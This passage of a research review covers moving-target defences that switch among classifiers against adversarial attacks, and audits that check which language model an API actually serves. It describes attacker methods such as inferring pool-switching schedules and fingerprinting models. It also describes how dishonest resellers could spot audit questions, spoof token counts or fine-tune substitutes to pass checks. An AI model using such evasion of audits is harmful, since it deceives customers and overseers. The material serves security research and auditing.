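If every image is hostile, the best mix uses the recurrent network 66.5% of the time, the convolutional one 27.4% and the feed-forward one 6.1%. All three attacks then cause errors on about 70% of images, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. The error rate is 76% if the networks are picked with equal probability, and 88% if only the best single network is used. By the same figures, an attacker who knew which network would answer each query, and matched the attack to it, would cause errors 90% of the time. Concealing the choice therefore lowers the error rate by about 20 percentage points, but most attacks still succeed.

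Sengupta and colleagues tested six published networks on the ImageNet photographs, against attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image. The mix classified 42% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone. It left out two of the six networks. One of these, VGG-16, is closely related to VGG-19, which the mix used. The attack built on VGG-16 cut that network's accuracy to 21.7% and VGG-19's to 26.5%, so including both networks would add little protection against it.

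This defence depends on attacks transferring poorly between the networks. Sengupta and colleagues call this property differential immunity and say the defence is limited mainly by how rare it is. Their measure of it runs from 0 to 1, and their pools of networks scored only 0.29 and 0.34.

Including a weak model can also make switching worse than not switching. After the team trained the digit networks to resist attacks, the most robust one misclassified at most 20% of attacked images. Choosing among all three with equal probability raised that maximum to about 23%, because one attack fooled the recurrent network 40% of the time. Based on the published error rates, dropping the recurrent network and using the convolutional one 60% of the time and the feed-forward one 40% would lower the maximum to 16%.

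### When a mixture beats its best member

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved exactly when drawing between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single change fools both. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if

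P > |η₁ − η₂|.

When this holds, an even split is best, and the attacker succeeds on a fraction (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2 of inputs. Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone.

For example, if the attacker can fool one model on 40% of inputs and the other on 50%, and P is 30%, an even split lowers the attacker's success to 30%. If the attacker could fool the second model on 80% of inputs, mixing could not be worthwhile, because P can't exceed 40%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that P is hard to make large in practice because attacks transfer between models. The theorem assumes that the attacker tailors the attack to each input. MTDeep's attacker chooses one type of attack for all inputs, so its solutions can have uneven shares.

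Dbouk and Shanbhag's earlier paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), shows how easily a test can overrate the defence of switching models at random. Other researchers had reported that choosing at random between two specially trained networks made image classification about 15% more robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the attack used in that test followed the average of the two networks' gradients, so it could miss changes that would fool one of the networks. Their replacement attack works through the networks one at a time and keeps each change that does not make the pool more accurate. Against this attack, the random pair was less robust than a single network trained in the standard way to resist attacks.

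### Pools that expire

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) objected that MTDeep relies only on the attacker not knowing which of a few networks is answering. An attacker who has copies of them all can look for an input that fools every one. The paper's alternative, designed for systems such as driver assistance, trains new networks on each device after it is sold, so that the attacker has no copies. Attacks built on the factory's network still misled the new ones 7% to 17% of the time. The system therefore runs several networks, takes a majority vote and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.

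*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses secret networks and replaces them regularly. It makes ten variants of a base network by adding random noise to its weights and retraining each variant on differently transformed images. It also trains some of them to resist attacks. All ten classify each image, and Morphence returns the answer with the highest confidence rather than choosing a network at random. After 1,000 queries, it replaces all ten with a new set.

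The table shows accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for Morphence and a single network trained to resist attacks. Nine of the ten networks in each CIFAR-10 pool were also trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, single network | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, single network | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 42.4% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
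| Optimised attack (C&W) | 0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| Repeated queries (SPSA) | 59.4% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| One-step attack built on a copy of the target | 72.8% | 74.1% | 39.3% | 40.8% |

The large gain against the optimised attack is misleading. The attacker built that attack on the base network, which never answers queries, so the gain shows that the attack transfers poorly to the variants. In the last row, the attacker trained a copy on the target's answers and so learned how the whole pool behaves. Morphence's advantage against this attack was less than two percentage points on both datasets.

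Amich and Eshete also tested whether replacing the pool stops old attacks from working. They found images that fooled the first pool and replayed them against the next four, whose networks the attacker had never queried. The replayed attacks failed 87% of the time on MNIST but only 21% of the time on CIFAR-10. All the pools came from the same base network, which probably made their weaknesses similar.

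*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Scheduler for Morphence* (Annem, 2026) uses a game like MTDeep's to choose among Morphence's variants, this time for vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. Annem reports that strategic switching improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

### Attackers who study the switching

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested MTDeep, Morphence and two similar defences on Android and Windows software. The attacker, who did not know that the target switched models, trained four types of substitute model on the target's answers and used only disguised malware that fooled at least three of them. This method got malware past a defence up to 96% of the time on each of two Android datasets and up to 42% on Windows, where the attacker could make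 fewer kinds of change. A second method, which kept modifying a program until it evaded detection, usually needed fewer than 150 queries.

MTDeep failed because its game-solving step selected one model as the best and used it every time instead of switching. Theory predicts this when one model is clearly stronger than the others. The result resembles that of Fenaux and colleagues, whose defender could rarely risk using an undefended model.

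Morphence did switch models, but an attacker could work out when. Rashid and Such submitted the same program up to 10,000 times and watched for the verdict to change. They inferred from the changes that the pool of models expired after at most 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish the attack within one pool's lifetime. With a language model, the attacker would have to compare many answers from before and after a suspected switch, because even a fixed model varies its wording.

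StratDef, which chooses a model for each query from several different types, held up best in most of the tests. In one Android test, fewer than 1% of attacks built on substitutes got past it. A disguised program that got past StratDef once did so again in 53% to 95% of attempts, depending on the dataset, compared with 100% for the other three defences. Rashid and Such recommend pools of very different models and a switching rule that does not depend only on users' activity. They also advise defenders to assume that attackers will discover the settings.

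In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested an attacker who repeats each probe. Their defender had 50 simple classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features, and randomised the verdict instead of switching models. If 80% of the classifiers voted to accept an input, the defender accepted it with probability 0.8. Across five datasets, including phishing pages and mouse movements, this lowered the success of an unsuspecting attacker by an average of 22.9%.

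The attacker then sent every probe five times and kept only those that the defender accepted each time. An input with 80% of the votes passes this test about a third of the time, while one with 99% passes 95% of the time, so repetition selects inputs that work on nearly every classifier. It recovered 16.7% in attack success, leaving attacks only 5.1% less successful on average than against the same classifiers without randomisation. It also required five times as many probes, which would matter more to an attacker facing a strict query limit.

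### Switching in response to the attacker's belief

A defender could estimate what the attacker has learned and act before the attacker becomes too confident. Roy and colleagues propose this for computer networks, where the attacker is trying to identify each machine's operating system. They simulated an attacker who used details of recorded network traffic, such as packet lifetimes and window sizes. The probability the attacker assigned to the true configuration rose close to 1. It reached 0.9 after only a few observations for some machines, but took as many as 15 for Unix-like systems, which resemble one another. The probability assigned to Ubuntu, for example, rose only gradually because macOS produced similar traffic.

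Roy and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the belief to choose when and how to deceive, but they tested no deceptions and kept the machines' configurations fixed. The operator of a language model could try something similar by running a fingerprinting classifier on the responses sent to each account and switching models once the classifier's confidence passed a threshold. An attacker who spread the probes over several accounts would keep each account below that threshold. The attacker might also learn to trigger a switch on purpose, a danger Rashid and Such see in rules driven by users' activity.

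### Pools and routers of language models

Fingerprinting tools such as LLMmap and AdaptPrint assume that the target model stays fixed. *AdaptPrint* justifies this on the grounds that operators usually take much longer to replace a model than an attacker takes to probe it. The assumption is reasonable for scheduled upgrades, but it fails if the operator picks a model at random for every query. Even if there were only a 30% chance of a new pick before each query, LLMmap would get through all eight of its questions without a new pick partway in only 8% of runs. The published accuracy figures therefore do not apply to such a service.

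An adaptive attacker would classify each response separately. Sun and colleagues' classifier nearly always identified which of five chat models wrote a single unaltered response, so a few responses might be enough to identify the main models in a small pool. The attacker still couldn't predict which model would answer next, unless the operator kept one model for a whole conversation to avoid abrupt changes of style. In that case, the attacker could identify the model in the first few turns and attack in the later ones.

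Using a router, which chooses the model by how hard the question is, conceals the model less well than choosing at random, because an attacker who learned the rule could word a request to reach the weaker model. Switching also leaves signs that more than one model is running, and an audit like the one in *Betting against the simulator* can detect them.

Results on transfer between language models suggest that an operator would have to choose a pool's models carefully. Based on the figures in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, the GCG attack would succeed 57% of the time against an equal mix of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 4 Mini, but 29% against Phi alone. An operator worried about GCG would therefore do better to run Phi alone. No mix of the three models would have stopped the Inpainting attack.

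Switching also has drawbacks for honest users. In MTDeep's ImageNet test, the mix that was best against constant attack would have classified about 92% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the most accurate network. A chatbot that switches models might answer a question well one day and less well the next. The operator also has to test and secure every model in the pool, including its system prompt and its refusals, and repeat the work whenever one of them changes. Drawing one model per query needs no more computation than running a single model of the same size, but Morphence runs all ten of its models for every answer.

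## What is seen in deployed services

Most of the evidence about live services comes from buyers checking what they have bought. They can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model the seller named, but the seller controls what they see and may want to mislead them. These audits can show that a service does not behave like the named model, but they rarely establish what is running instead.

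### Comparing a service with published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited companies that sell API access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. A company might quantise a model (store its weights less precisely) to save money, or watermark or fine-tune it, without telling customers.

The team ran Meta's published weights on its own machines, collected responses to the same prompts from both sources, and computed a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

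discrepancy = (average similarity of two reference responses) + (average similarity of two service responses) − 2 × (average similarity of one response from each).

The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same character. In the earlier three-candidate example, similarity could be 1 for two responses in the same class and 0 otherwise. The discrepancy between A and B is then 0.46 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.14, and between A and C it is 0.50. If the service runs the reference model unchanged, the discrepancy should be close to zero. The team estimated how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce by repeatedly comparing pairs of samples from the reference model.

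In simulations, a test using about ten responses to each of 25 prompts detected quantised and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across the alterations tested. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

In summer 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints (each a model served by one provider) from nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both of the precisions commonly used to run them. All four of Perplexity's endpoints differed, and none of Microsoft Azure's or Together AI's did. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.) Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Anyone can download Meta's weights, so the reference model is certain, but the audit did not establish why the 11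 endpoints differed.

Sending the same prompts repeatedly may also reveal an audit, and a dishonest provider could then answer those prompts with the model it claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and sending each one to the service once. A local copy of the claimed model answers each prompt 100 times. The test scores every response by how highly the local copy ranks its words as likely next words, then expresses the rank of the service's response among the 100 local ones as a fraction r between 0 and 1.

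If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. With the n fractions sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly they are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

The team applied the test to four live endpoints and found clear differences in two, both serving Llama 3.2 3B. The test flagged Nebius's endpoint in 96% of trials and Novita's in 99%. An audit can also mislead. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a third endpoint, Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B, in every trial, but the only fault Zhu and colleagues found was a missing space at the start of each response. Once they restored the space, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the endpoint in about a fifth of trials.

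Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantised versions of Gemma and Mistral. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider who knows the method. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check proprietary models.

### Watching for changes

A service that passes an audit may change the next day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a test cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities that some services report for the likeliest tokens. It averages these over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

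S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where m is the number of tokens seen and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second period. Averaging is necessary because these numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

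The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models. The team had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The changes are therefore unconfirmed, and the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. At least one change, on a model served by Chutes, was probably superficial, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

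The method works only if the service reports log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. Providers can also obstruct it. During the study, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

### Unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading proprietary models without disclosing how they obtain it. They often operate in countries where the official service is unavailable. The team identified 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them.

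Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models from each of three resellers. LLMmap, with newer models added to its database, identified a different model from the one claimed for 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%). Three others matched the claimed model but were unusually far from its stored fingerprint. The team did not contact the resellers, and nobody has confirmed which models they were running.

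Benchmark scores support some of these identifications and cast doubt on others. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner had the fingerprint of DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first, and scored 39 percentage points below the official service on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Both results suggest that the customer was not getting the reasoning model. LLMmap also identified two resellers' GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only nine billion parameters, but both scored within eight points of the official GPT-5 on AIME. A model that small is very unlikely to do so well, so LLMmap probably misidentified the model, though the resellers may still have been running something other than GPT-5.

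A correct fingerprint does not guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% when accessed directly from Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money.

The 45.83% failure rate (11 of 24 endpoints) is not a reliable estimate of how often resellers substitute models, because LLMmap's false alarm rate is uncertain. In a test with known models, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 3% and a detection rate of 95%, which imply that about 11 of the 24 endpoints were running the wrong model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found far more false alarms. LLMmap flagged five of 16 honest endpoints, and 19 of 30 in a test that varied the system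 prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. At the first of these false alarm rates, and with the same detection rate, the 11 failures would imply only five or six substitutions. At the second, about 15 endpoints would have failed even if every reseller had been honest. Fang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their result agrees with the earlier finding that unfamiliar configurations greatly reduce LLMmap's accuracy.

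Their own method, KBF, asks for numerical facts so obscure that the claimed model only just knows them. A model tends to repeat its answers to such questions, including the wrong ones, while other models often answer differently. The auditor first asks the official service the same questions twice to measure how often it disagrees with itself, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, p₀. If the reseller's answers then differ from the recorded ones k times out of n, the test computes

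Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀),

and flags the endpoint if this is below 5%. For example, with 200 questions and p₀ = 5%, an honest reseller should disagree about ten times, and would disagree 20 or more times in fewer than three audits out of a thousand. In tests with known models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints.

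Fang and colleagues reported detailed results for 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms. KBF flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and none of the six endpoints sold as GPT-5.4 was flagged. One platform's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from the official service 43.8% of the time, about as often as a completely different model would. The official service differed from its own earlier answers 1.3% of the time. Another platform's Claude Opus 4.6 differed 19.7% of the time, which might mean that the platform sent some requests to another model or used unusual settings.

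Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. This fits deliberate substitution, since each company sold both versions under the same name. But Fang and colleagues say establishing the cause would take independent evidence, and none of the platforms confirmed what it was running.

| Audit | Responses per test | Live endpoints | Flagged | What the result establishes |
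|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200–250, repeated ten times | 31 | 11 (35%) | Differs from Meta's weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 4 | 2 (50%) | Differs from a local copy |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 24 per period, one an hour | 189 | 29 (15%) | Probably changed over time |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | LLMmap's 8 probes | 24 | 11 (46%) | LLMmap names another model |
| Fang and colleagues | Answers to 224–681 questions | 28 | 7 (25%) | Differs from the official service |

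These shares can't be combined into a general rate of cheating, because the audits tested for different things and most covered services that were popular or already under suspicion.

### Sellers who recognise the audit

A dishonest reseller that can tell when a customer is testing it could send the test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheap one, with no need to disguise the cheap model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on several common kinds of audit question, including questions about identity and requests for random numbers. The classifier recognised 98% of these questions and wrongly flagged only 1% of real users' requests, so a reseller using it would rarely pay for the expensive model to answer ordinary requests. If each of LLMmap's eight probes had an independent 98% chance of recognition, the real model would answer all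 eight in 85% of audits.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, then compare how often it gives each answer with results from the official service. Using five questions and 250 requests, they detected most substitutions among 16 models, for less than five US cents per audit. If a reseller sends only some requests to the real model, the method can also estimate the share that goes to the substitute. But the estimate applies only to the audit questions, and a reseller who recognises them can send them all to the real model.

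KBF's questions were much harder to recognise. The classifier caught none of them without having seen similar questions, and 40% after seeing one example. An auditor can also keep generating new questions in private. But the method needs a model that gives enough stable answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* found only six stable facts for one OLMo model, so it could not use the method there.

Ordinary conversation also avoids recognition, but it causes false alarms if the auditor compares it with the wrong reference. *Contagious Fingerprints* used Gao and colleagues' test to compare models' answers late in a long conversation with the same models' answers in new conversations, and the test wrongly rejected the match 55% to 100% of the time. The auditor has to give the reference model the same conversation history, as an attacker does when calibrating probes.

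Asking the service which model it runs doesn't help, because in the same experiments a system prompt like one a reseller might use made every substitute answer with the advertised model's name. A reseller willing to spend more could also fine-tune the cheap model with GhostPrint, a method Zhang, Li and Wang developed to pass audits.

### Anonymous models whose makers came forward

Companies sometimes test a new model under a code name before its official launch. They usually reveal the model's identity later, so guesses about it can be checked against a confirmed answer, which the audits lack.

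Ox Alpha, the anonymous model mentioned earlier, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its identity and got no credible answer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, started instead from the technical details in its listing. Of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, 48 accepted the same amount of input as Ox Alpha. Six of those also had the same output limit, and three of the six had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and an entry that pointed to Zhipu's latest model.

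Xi then used token counts. A service reports how many tokens it received, which is the length of the user's message u plus the length of any hidden system prompt s. If two services divide text into tokens in the same way, the difference between their counts is

[T(s₁) + T(u)] − [T(s₂) + T(u)] = T(s₁) − T(s₂),

where T counts tokens. The message cancels out, so the difference is the same for every message. Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's. Three unrelated models also seemed to differ from Ox Alpha by a constant or nearly constant amount on short prompts, but across 20 prompts of different lengths the difference varied by six to nine tokens. GLM-5.2 gave the same constant difference as GLM-5.3, so the token test could identify the family but not the version.

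On 26 August, Zhipu AI confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released its weights. Xi repeated the token test on the public model and again found a difference of 75. Xi's dated files from 23 August point to GLM-5.3, but Xi had not published a prediction before the announcement or identified the model as the Flash version. Other users, who had sent more than 600 requests, had also traced Ox Alpha to the GLM-5 generation.

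This method does not use the text of Ox Alpha's responses, so rewriting them would not have hidden the model. Falsifying the token counts would have worked better. In a separate test, Xi made a service running Moonshot's Kimi report the counts of a GLM model, and it passed the token test as GLM. It still called itself Kimi when asked, so an operator would have to disguise both the token counts and the model's answers about its identity. The method depends on a public listing and reported token counts, which a customer-service chatbot usually does not provide.

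Xi found 20 such anonymous releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. Xiaomi, for instance, later described Hunter Alpha as an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. One of the 20 had stayed anonymous for more than eight months. In ten cases where the model's identity later became known, the original listing never pointed to the wrong company. These cases do not show how often outsiders could have identified the models, because most of those listings had already partly revealed the name.

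Companies also test unnamed models on comparison sites, where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Someone who could recognise the models could vote for a favourite every time and distort the ranking. One simple way to identify a model is to ask it who it is, a method for which Zhu and colleagues cite work by Yangsibo Huang and others on manipulating these rankings. The answer is usually too coarse to identify a version, but it might be enough for someone rigging votes, who only needs to recognise the favourite among the models in the contest.

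### Concealment and accountability

The people who identified models in these cases were all researchers or curious users, so the cases do not show how often attackers do the same. But attackers could use the same methods, so the operator's interest in concealing the model conflicts with the customer's interest in checking which one it is.

An operator's best argument for concealing its model is that identifying the model sometimes makes an attack much more effective, as the prompt-injection competition showed. An operator that has promised customers a working chatbot rather than a particular model can reasonably keep the supplier secret. Publishing the name would save every attacker the work of fingerprinting, while most users would gain little from knowing it.

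Customers can argue that a hidden substitution may do more harm than an attack. Someone who asked one of the resold Gemini services medical questions would have received mostly wrong answers, with no attacker involved. Researchers who test a model's safety through a reseller may publish results about the wrong system. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three resellers' versions gave less harmful responses than Google's own, so a researcher who tested only those versions would have underestimated the risk.

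The conflict between concealing a model and letting outsiders audit it is less serious for resellers that name the model they sell. A company that advertises GPT-5 has already told attackers which model to prepare for, so disguising its responses gives it little protection and mainly prevents customers from checking the claim. An operator that has not named its model does face the conflict, because anyone who can audit the service from outside can also fingerprint it.

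The conflict between concealing a model and identifying it is hardest to resolve for investigators. White and colleagues developed their conversation classifier partly to trace scams back to the companies whose models power them. A scammer could rewrite every message with a second model, as a cautious operator might, and would have no reason to cooperate with any disclosure system. Investigators would then need a classifier trained on rewritten text, and any improvement in rewriting for honest operators would also make scammers harder to trace.

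As a compromise, a provider willing to cooperate can disclose its model to an auditor but not to the public. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider first shows an auditor certified copies of its models. The auditor later checks whether the reasoning summaries that accompany the live service's answers are statistically consistent with the claimed model, without access to the live system. However, if the provider produces summaries and answers separately, the check covers only the summaries, so the provider could write the summaries with the advertised model and the answers with a cheaper one.

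Attested hardware could give stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the exact program and data it has loaded. The operator could show this statement to an auditor and keep the model's name from everyone else. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest attested hardware for researchers who can use open-weight models. A reseller of a proprietary model could not produce the statement alone, because only the vendor has the weights. The statement would also have to cover every response, or the reseller could use the attested machine for audits and a cheaper one for customers.

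A cryptographic proof could show, without special hardware, that a particular model produced a response, but it takes too much computation for ordinary use. Chauvin and colleagues note that one system needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose that model vendors offer a service for checking identity independently. This would help customers of honest resellers, but it could also confirm a model's identity to an attacker unless the vendor limited who could use it.
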